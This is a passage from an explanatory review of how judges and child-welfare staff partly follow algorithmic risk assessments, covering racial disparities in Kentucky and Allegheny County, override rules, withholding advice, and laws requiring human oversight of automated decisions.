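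The April 2025 version of Albright's study omits the racial analysis and concentrates on whether recommendations change decisions. Albright's December 2025 CV lists that study as under revision for a journal and puts the 2019 paper under the heading "resting." The omission does not amount to a retraction, and Stevenson's work on Kentucky also traced a wider racial gap to regional differences. But the 8-point estimate is imprecise and absent from the current paper, so it deserves less confidence than the finding that recommendations changed bail decisions.

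### Experiments that vary only the defendant

Experiments can show whether an official would treat the same person differently if that person were richer or of another race, because researchers can change that one detail and keep the rest of the case the same. This is hard to tell from court records.

In *Impact of Risk Assessment on Judges' Fairness in Sentencing Relatively Poor Defendants*, Skeem, Scurich and Monahan (2019) gave 340 judges a written case, varied whether the defendant was relatively poor or relatively affluent, and randomly chose which judges also received risk assessment information. That information made judges less likely to choose incarceration for the affluent defendant and more likely to choose it for the poor one.

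One explanation is that the information changed how the judges interpreted poverty. A judge thinking about blame may see a deprived background as a reason for mercy, while a judge thinking about future crime may see it as a sign that the defendant is likely to reoffend. If so, a risk score could increase economic disparity even if it didn't include income.

The experiment is good evidence that a score can change how judges respond to poverty, because the participants were judges and the information was randomly assigned. It is much weaker evidence about the size of the effect in court, because the judges read a short description, heard no lawyers and sentenced no real defendants.

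For *Disparate Interactions* (2019), Green and Chen had members of the public read short profiles of defendants and estimate their risk, with or without a tool's prediction. Showing the prediction led to higher estimates for Black defendants and lower estimates for white defendants, because participants deviated from the tool in different directions for the two groups.

In their later experiment, with 2,140 participants, those who saw a risk assessment in pretrial cases became more sensitive to risk when deciding whom to detain, which slightly increased the racial gap in detention. Suppose one group's predicted risk averages 10 percentage points higher than another's. If each extra point of risk raises the chance of detention by 1 point, the gap in detention is 10 points. If seeing a score raises that effect to 1.2 points, the gap becomes 12 points, even if people apply the same standard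 to both groups.

Experiments with lay participants can show that a reaction is possible, but not that judges share it, because lay participants have no legal training, no experience of similar cases and no accountability for their decisions. In Alon-Barkat and Busuioc's Dutch experiments, for example, members of the public were more likely to follow advice that fitted a stereotype, while civil servants were not.

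### Allegheny County's staff and the tool alone

In *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions*, Cheng and colleagues (2022) compared the reports that staff chose to investigate while using the AFST with those the tool would have selected alone. The staff's decisions were less racially disparate than the tool's. The researchers reached the same conclusion when they repeated the analysis with corrected data that the county later supplied.

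Interviews and observation suggested that staff narrowed the gap by looking at the family's whole situation and making allowances for what they saw as the tool's limitations. Their overrides appear to have had the opposite effect from those in Kentucky, which put Black defendants at a greater disadvantage.

The comparison assumes a hypothetical agency where the AFST decides alone, which Allegheny County never allowed. *Algorithms, Humans, and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems* (Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan, 2026) calls the exercise "purely theoretical" for this reason, and instead compares staff decisions before and after the county introduced the tool in August 2016.

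The analysis covers 79,725 reports from January 2010 to September 2019, nearly all the reports for which staff could choose whether to investigate. A report counted as Black if it named at least one Black child, and as white if it named a white child and no Black child. The table shows how many percentage points higher the investigation rate was for Black reports than for white reports.

| Reports compared | Gap before the tool | Gap with the tool | Reduction |
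|---|---|---|---|
| All reports | 10.9 | 7.6 | 3.3 (31%) |
| Reports with the same score | 6.4 | 3.3 | 3.1 (48%) |
| Reports scoring 18 to 20 | about 9 | about 3 | 6.0 (65%) |

(The last two rows also adjust for the allegation, who made the report and the children's ages. Rittenhouse and colleagues applied a later version of the score to earlier reports so that they could compare the two periods.)

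The gap in investigation rates between Black and white families narrowed most among high-scoring reports, which the county requires staff to investigate unless a supervisor agrees to skip it. Staff investigated more of these reports after the county adopted the tool, and the increase was larger for white families. Across all reports, the unadjusted investigation rate fell by about 4 percentage points for Black families and less than 1 percentage point for white families.

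Racial gaps in investigation rates also varied less among staff in Allegheny County after the tool was introduced. Before then, a few of the 29 staff members who handled at least 20 reports in each period had investigated Black families far more often than white families. Such large gaps were less common afterwards. In Kentucky, the recommendation seems to have made judges' decisions differ more, because some judges responded to it and others did not. Allegheny County staff shared an office, and a supervisor had to approve any decision to override the tool's strongest warning.

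### How far the tool explains the change

Other changes in the county could also have narrowed the gap. The gap in investigations narrowed sharply in the year the county introduced the AFST but partly widened again later. It stayed narrower among high-scoring reports, so the rule for those reports is a more convincing explanation than a general effort to reduce disparity.

Rittenhouse and colleagues estimated the score's effect on removals from home using a comparison group of abuse reports that must be investigated under Pennsylvania law, whatever the score. Relative to that group, the racial gap in removals within three months fell by 1.7 percentage points, about half its earlier size. Chance alone would produce a change at least that large about 6 per cent of the time. Investigators did not see the score, so any effect must have come from which families staff sent them to visit.

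The estimates have also changed between versions. The reduction in the gap across all reports went from 2.0 points in Rittenhouse and colleagues' 2023 draft to 3.3 in the published version. The estimate for reports with the same score changed less, from 2.7 points to 3.1. The draft discloses that Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan built the AFST under contract with the county. Their involvement is a reason to want an independent replication, though the data came from the county's records rather than from the developers.

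Some of the original gap may have reflected differences in how much danger children faced. Rittenhouse and colleagues cite several studies in which racial gaps in reports and foster care shrank, and sometimes reversed, after researchers accounted for income. But they also cite a Michigan study in which calls about Black children were 55 per cent more likely to lead to foster care than calls about white children with the same potential for future maltreatment.

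Researchers in Allegheny County tried to isolate the racial disparity that differences in risk did not explain. They compared children who were equally likely to enter foster care within six months if left at home. Because of selective labels, they could only estimate a range for the disparity. Before the county adopted the tool, staff investigated Black families about 9 to 10 percentage points more often than white families with the same risk. Afterwards, the difference was about 6 to 7 points.

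Closing a gap could still harm children if staff overlooked more of those in danger. The records provide some evidence that this did not happen. The share of reports that staff did not investigate but that were followed by a child's removal within six months fell from 1.5 to 1.2 per cent for white families and from 3.0 to 2.7 per cent for Black families. Investigations that confirmed no allegation also became less common for both groups. However, both measures depend partly on the agency's own decisions, so if it judges Black families more harshly, some needless investigations of them will count as justified.

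### Why both Allegheny findings can be true

Cheng and colleagues measured the effect of staff judgment by comparing staff who used the tool with the tool acting alone. Rittenhouse and colleagues compared staff who used the tool with staff who didn't have it, which measures the effect of the tool. Both studies found a smaller gap when staff used the tool.

An invented example shows how this can happen. Suppose staff receive 100 reports about Black families, 30 with high scores, and 100 about white families, 20 with high scores. Without the tool, staff investigate 80 per cent of the high-scoring Black families, 50 per cent of the high-scoring white families and 30 per cent of everyone else. If the tool alone determined who was investigated, staff would investigate all the high-scoring families and no others. In practice, staff who have the tool follow its high scores but ignore its low ones,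 so they investigate every high-scoring family and still investigate 30 per cent of the rest.

| Who decides | Black families investigated | White families investigated | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff without the tool | 45 | 34 | 11 |
| Tool alone | 30 | 20 | 10 |
| Staff with the tool | 51 | 44 | 7 |

The racial gap is 11 when staff decide alone, 10 when the tool decides alone, and 7 when staff use the tool. Staff with the tool follow the same rule for both groups. The gap falls from 11 to 7 mainly because, before they had the tool, staff overlooked a larger share of high-scoring white families than of high-scoring families in the other group.

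If staff had followed the tool in a random half of cases, their gap would have been halfway between 11 and 10. To get below both numbers, they had to follow it more often in some kinds of cases than in others. The real studies used different periods and methods, so their gaps can't be combined in one table like this. But if both studies are right, following the tool selectively probably helped to narrow the gap in Allegheny County.

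### When selective adherence narrows a gap

How much advice changes a group's treatment depends on how often it differs from what officials would have decided alone, and how often they then switch to follow it. In Kentucky, the advice differed from judges' usual decisions about equally often for Black and white defendants, in roughly 70 per cent of low- and moderate-risk cases. In those cases, judges switched for a quarter of white defendants but only an eighth of Black defendants, so a gap in treatment opened. In Allegheny County, staff had already been investigating Black families more often among high-scoring reports, so they had more decisions to change for white families. The gap could therefore narrow even if staff followed the warning equally often for both groups.

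Lenient advice narrows the gap between two groups when officials change more decisions for the group they had been treating more harshly, and widens it when they change more for the other group. Harsh advice has the opposite effect. If Kentucky's judges had started out much stricter with Black defendants and then followed the lenient recommendation mainly for them, bail decisions would have become more equal.

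Overrides also narrow a gap when they correct a tool that overstates one group's risk. Suppose uneven policing makes an arrest-based score too high for many Black defendants. A judge who discounts arrests for minor conduct will override harsh recommendations more often for Black defendants, and the decisions will be fairer than the recommendations. A judge who makes excuses for white defendants with long records will widen the gap. Both judges follow the tool selectively, so an auditor needs to know which cases they override, as well as how often they override for each group.

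## Rules and designs that take partial adherence into account

Agencies know that officials will follow a tool only in some cases, and they can plan for this by making overrides harder, showing the advice less often, changing the advice itself, or giving more freedom to officials who use it well. Researchers have tested few of these measures in the field.

### Defaults, written reasons and approval

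In Allegheny County, staff who receive one of the highest-scoring reports see the words "High Risk Protocol" instead of a number. Investigation is the default for these reports, and staff need a supervisor's approval to skip it. For low-scoring reports, staff see a notice recommending against an investigation, but they can order one without approval. The county had no low-risk rule until November 2018, and at first it covered only about 4 per cent of reports, according to Rittenhouse and colleagues. These rules make it harder to skip a high-risk investigation than to open a low-risk one, which makes sense if missing a case of abuse is worse than investigating a family needlessly.

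The investigation rate for reports that qualified for the strongest warning rose by 13 percentage points after the county adopted the tool. The county introduced the score and the approval rule together, so either could explain the rise. In the tool's early years, a software fault left the warning off some reports that should have carried it. De-Arteaga and colleagues found that staff investigated these reports about as often as those with the warning, even when the displayed score was more than 12 points too low. If the approval rule were the main cause of the rise, staff should have skipped more of the unmarked reports. But errors that large were uncommon, and these families' records may have been alarming enough to prompt an investigation anyway.

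Some agencies also require a written reason for every override. Writing one takes time, so officials will override only when they feel strongly. For example, an official who makes 100 overrides a year might keep the 40 they feel sure about and drop the 60 they feel less sure about. Decisions improve if officials are more often right when they feel sure.

| Share of overrides that are right | Errors compared with the tool alone, no form | Errors compared with the tool alone, with the form |
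|---|---|---|
| 60% when sure, 30% when less sure | 16 more | 8 fewer |
| 40% when sure, 55% when less sure | 2 more | 8 more |

The form prevents the same number of overrides in both rows, but it helps only in the first. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Green (2021) listed written reasons and supervisor approval among the measures that researchers still needed to evaluate. Such measures can also lead officials to override recommendations without recording it. For example, a Virginia pretrial officer who faced a limit on overrides changed answers in the assessment instead.

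An agency that makes a recommendation hard to override should issue it less often. McLaughlin and Spiess prove this under certain technical conditions. If officials hesitate to reject advice to detain, they will detain some people they have good reason to release. Recommending detention only at higher levels of risk reduces this harm. By the same reasoning, a county whose staff need approval to skip an investigation after a warning should set a higher threshold for the warning than if staff could freely ignore it.

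### Withholding the advice in some cases

McLaughlin and Spiess also suggest giving no recommendation when the tool is least certain. One of their examples, with numbers added here, shows why this could help. The tool and the official each have one clue about a defendant, a number equally likely to fall anywhere from 0 to 1. If released, the defendant will get into trouble only if the two clues add up to at least 1. Detaining a defendant needlessly is as harmful as releasing one who gets into trouble.

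An official working alone does best by detaining people when the official's own clue is above 0.5, and makes the wrong decision 25 per cent of the time. The agency could have the tool recommend detention whenever the tool's clue is above 0.5 and release otherwise. Or the agency could show the tool's recommendation only when the tool's clue is in the top or bottom third.

| Advice the official receives | Wrong decisions, no penalty for defying the tool | Wrong decisions, with a penalty |
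|---|---|---|
| None | 25% | 25% |
| A recommendation in every case | 12.5% | 13.9% |
| No recommendation in the middle third | 8.3% | 9.0% |

(With the penalty, an error made against the advice costs the official twice as much as the same error made in line with it.)

Withholding advice helps even when there is no penalty for defying it, because an official who receives no recommendation can infer that the tool's clue is middling. It helps slightly more when there is a penalty, because officials don't have to fear defying advice they never received. These gains require officials to know why the recommendation is missing, because someone who assumes the computer has failed would learn nothing from its absence.

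Ben-Michael and colleagues looked for a similar rule in the early data from Dane County. They estimated how the printout changed commissioners' errors at different combinations of the PSA's three results, counting new arrests as the outcome. They then searched for the rule that would produce the fewest errors, considering only rules that respond consistently to higher scores. That rule would provide the printout only for people with a violence flag and fairly high scores for both missed hearings and new arrests, so commissioners would not receive it for the vast majority of defendants.

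This rule would prevent about one error in every 100 cases, compared with never showing the printout. That is a small gain to rely on when the simple comparison of errors with and without the printout had a margin of about 7 percentage points either way. A search for the best rule also tends to pick up chance patterns along with real ones. In addition, the trial provided printouts at random, so commissioners could not infer anything about a defendant from receiving one. If printouts came only for the riskiest people, commissioners might react to receiving one before they read it.

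### When the best plan is not the best advice

A tool's designers usually work out the best decision and recommend it. Grand-Clément and Pauphilet (2022) show in *The Best Decisions Are Not the Best Advice* that this can make outcomes worse when officials make a series of decisions and follow only some of the advice. In their model, an official follows each recommendation with probability *θ* and otherwise decides as they would have without the tool.

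Their own example is abstract, but a court could face the same problem. Suppose judges normally release people with text reminders, and 80 in every 100 attend court and stay out of jail. A tool's designers find a better plan: release people under supervision and give anyone who misses a check-in a second chance. If judges follow both parts, 85 in every 100 succeed. But if they order supervision and still revoke release at the first missed check-in, as they are used to doing, only 60 succeed.

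If judges follow each part of the plan with probability *θ*, the number who succeed is

80(1 − *θ*) + *θ*[85*θ* + 60(1 − *θ*)] = 80 − 20*θ* + 25*θ*².

| Adherence to each recommendation | People who succeed, out of 100 |
|---|---|
| 0% | 80 |
| 40% | 76 |
| 60% | 77 |
| 80% | 80 |
| 90% | 82 |
| 100% | 85 |

At 60 per cent adherence, recommending the best plan leaves the court worse off than having no tool, because many people start supervision without getting the second chance that makes it work. The plan is worth recommending only if adherence exceeds 80 per cent. Below that, the court should recommend its old practice or find a way to guarantee the second chance, perhaps by making it automatic. In one version of Grand-Clément and Pauphilet's example, the threshold is 95 per cent. They also prove that at any level of partial adherence, recommending the best plan can do arbitrarily worse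 than the old practice.

Partial adherence can also help. If the tool's plan has a flaw at the second step and the official's habits happen to correct it, combining the plan with those habits can do better than either alone.

A single bail decision has no later steps to plan for, so if judges follow all advice equally often, the best decision is also the best advice. The two can differ if judges follow some recommendations more often than others. Suppose outright release would avoid 10 units of harm but judges accept that advice 30 per cent of the time, while supervised release would avoid 7 units and they accept it 60 per cent of the time. Recommending supervised release then avoids more harm on average, 4.2 units compared with 3. *Learning Recommendations under Imperfect Human Compliance with Record-Level Differential Privacy* (2026) uses a model of this kind, in which the probability of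 each human action depends on both the advice and the situation. Its examples are driving, home heating and irrigation.

The best field evidence comes from a warehouse of the Chinese retailer Alibaba, where software recommended a box for each order. Grand-Clément and Pauphilet report that Sun and colleagues changed the recommendation for orders in which workers were likely to overrule it. Overrides fell by 19.3 per cent and packing time by 4.5 per cent.

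A court would find this harder than Alibaba, which can time every order, because the court would have to predict how judges will respond to advice they have never received. Judges may also stop trusting the tool's other advice if they learn that it recommends supervision for people it rates safe enough for outright release. Ge and colleagues' compliance-robust tools also take partial adherence into account, but they are designed to prevent wider gaps between groups whatever the pattern of adherence.

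### Giving more discretion to some officials

Angelova and colleagues found that about a tenth of judges did better than the tool when they overrode it. If a court could identify those judges, it could let them override freely and hold the others more closely to the recommendations.

The judges in that study each handled about 610 cases on average and released about 510 people. With that many releases, luck alone can move a judge's misconduct rate by about 3 percentage points in either direction. The average high-skill judge beat the tool by only 1.5 points, so many good judges would look worse than the tool and some poor ones would look better. For a new judge who had released 100 people, luck could move the rate by about 7 points.

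The rarity of good judges makes this worse. Suppose 10 of 100 judges are better than the tool and the other 90 are worse, and a review correctly classifies 80 per cent of each group. It would approve 8 of the better judges and 18 of the worse ones, so most of the 26 judges given extra freedom would be worse than the tool.

A fair review would also have to compare judges who receive similar cases or adjust for the differences, because a judge who mostly hears domestic violence cases might have a higher rate of misconduct among released defendants than a colleague who hears theft cases. The court would also need to account for differences in release rates and for lawful aims that the outcome data don't measure. Even then, a court administrator may have no authority to limit a judge's discretion.

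A less drastic measure is to tell officials how their past decisions turned out. Rittenhouse and colleagues report that Allegheny County's screening staff rarely learned what happened to families after making a recommendation, which gave them little opportunity to improve. De Véricourt and Gurkan, in theoretical work described by Grand-Clément and Pauphilet, show that a rational person who sees results only after choosing to act may never learn how good a machine is and may keep overruling it indefinitely. Judges are in a similar position because of the selective labels problem.

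A court could also allocate discretion by type of case instead of by judge. For example, it could use an algorithm only for cases with the highest and lowest risk, as in Rambachan's simulation. This avoids ranking judges, but it would still limit the discretion of good judges.

### When a decision counts as human

Many laws allow agencies to use a tool as long as a person makes the final decision. Green examined 41 policies on human oversight, including laws, proposals and guidance documents. Twenty restrict decisions made solely by automated means, 14 emphasise the official's discretion, and seven require human involvement to be "meaningful".

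The best-known restriction is Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law. With some exceptions, it gives people a right not to be subject to significant decisions based solely on automated processing. A separate directive places similar limits on criminal law enforcement. On a literal reading, an agency could avoid these limits by having someone approve every result without looking at it.

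In 2023, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the EU Court of Justice ruled that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on the score when deciding whether to offer a contract. This makes it harder for the two companies to avoid the rules on automated decisions, with the agency saying that it only supplied a number and the lender saying that a person decided. The test under the UK's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 is whether a human was meaningfully involved in taking the decision. Anyone applying it must consider, among other things, how far the decision was reached by profiling, the automated evaluation of a person.

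Both tests concern how much the official relies on the tool, but neither sets a figure. An agency's override rate would be a poor measure of that reliance, because officials may agree with the advice without relying on it, as Dane County's commissioners mostly did. Officials could also lower their agreement rate by overriding good advice. Even so, some of the guidance Green reviewed treats very frequent agreement as a sign that decisions are really automated.

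Courts in the United States have put more weight on discretion. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consider COMPAS scores at sentencing if they used their own discretion and received a list of concerns about the tool. It upheld Loomis's sentence partly because the trial court "would have imposed the same sentence regardless". Green calls this reasoning circular because a score can improve sentences only by changing some of them, so there is no reason to use one that isn't allowed to change any.

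Green's objection is strong against the court's stated reason for upholding this sentence, but weaker against the general rule that a score may inform a sentence without determining it. A judge can give a score some weight alongside other evidence, so that it changes the outcome in a few close cases. But neither the judge nor an appeal court can easily tell whether the score changed the outcome of a particular case.

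Under the EU's AI Act, people who oversee a high-risk AI system must be able to understand its limits, interpret its output, stay aware of automation bias and decide not to use the system in a particular case, according to the European Commission's *Article 14* text. This requirement does not yet apply to stand-alone high-risk systems, including those used in law enforcement. It was due to apply to them from 2 August 2026, but an amendment published nine days earlier postponed it to 2 December 2027, according to the National Law Review.

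Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) argue in *Automation bias in the AI Act* that the Act focuses on the companies that provide AI systems and does not adequately address design and context as causes of automation bias. A warning in a manual would not have given the Polish job-centre clerks more time to consider each result. The Act's list also includes excessive reliance but not insufficient reliance. Reminding the mid-Atlantic judges that they were free to disagree would not have helped them make better choices about which recommendations to override.

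### Does oversight protect people or excuse the tool?

Green argues that oversight rules have two flaws. The first is that people cannot reliably do what the rules ask. They ignore accurate advice and follow inaccurate advice, and automation bias persists even after training. Explanations can increase trust in wrong recommendations. London police judged matches from a live facial recognition system to be correct three times as often as they actually were.

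The second flaw, which follows from the first, is that people may accept a tool they would otherwise reject if they believe an official will catch its errors. The official then takes the blame when the tool fails. Green gives the example of Detroit, where police arrested a man because of a facial recognition match that was clearly wrong. The companies behind the system blamed the officers, and the police chief blamed "a horrible investigation", although the department's leaders had chosen to use the system.

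The main counterexample comes from Allegheny County, where staff were more likely to override mistaken warnings during a software fault. De-Arteaga and colleagues conclude that agencies should let people contradict a tool. But staff followed more than half of the mistaken warnings, so their oversight reduced the harm without preventing most of it.

Later evidence also makes Green's first claim look too broad. Dane County's commissioners made fewer needless cash bail orders than following the PSA would have produced, and Colorado's child-protection teams apparently made better choices with a score that they did not simply follow. Whether officials can correct a tool seems to depend on what else they know and how much time they have. Green's second claim still holds, because a law that merely requires a human in the loop does not ensure that officials have that knowledge or time.

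Green would therefore require an agency, before using a tool, to justify the decision in writing and give evidence that the proposed oversight works. The agency would then need approval through a public, democratic process. Green also argues that if people trust a tool only if officials override it often, the agency should improve the tool or stop using it. That goes too far if the overrides rest on facts that no tool could record, such as what a defendant says in a hearing. But requiring evidence in advance is reasonable, and an agency can collect much of it during a trial period.

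### What an agency should record

To measure the advice's influence and compare errors, Ben-Michael and colleagues needed basic facts about each case and a record of whether the official saw the advice, what it was, what the official decided and what happened next. Many agencies would struggle to supply this information. De-Arteaga and colleagues could not recreate the faulty scores for reports made before the tool was in use, and Goh and colleagues could not tell whether New York's judges had looked at the recommendations.

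| What to record | What it makes possible |
|---|---|
| The score and recommendation exactly as displayed, with the time, threshold and software version | Checking what advice the official actually received |
| Whether and when the official opened it | Distinguishing agreement from never having looked |
| Every change to the answers behind the score | Finding overrides made by editing the answers |
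| The full decision, who made it, any reason given and any supervisor's response | Measuring the direction and size of each override |
| How the case reached that official | Comparing officials fairly |
| Later outcomes for everyone, including time in jail | Measuring effects without leaving out people who were detained |
| Race, gender, age and income, stored apart from the tool | Detecting selective adherence |

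An official's unaided decision is the hardest thing to record. An agency could ask officials to enter a provisional decision before they see the score, which Green notes can also improve how people use an algorithm's advice. But officials might give less thought to a provisional decision because they know that advice is coming, or stick to it out of pride.

Withholding the advice in randomly chosen cases avoids both problems. A court with about 5,500 cases a year that withheld it in one case out of ten could measure its effect on agreement within a year, as precisely as the early Dane County data did. Effects on arrests or missed hearings are much smaller and could take tens of thousands of cases to measure, so most courts would have to record the same information in the same way and pool it.
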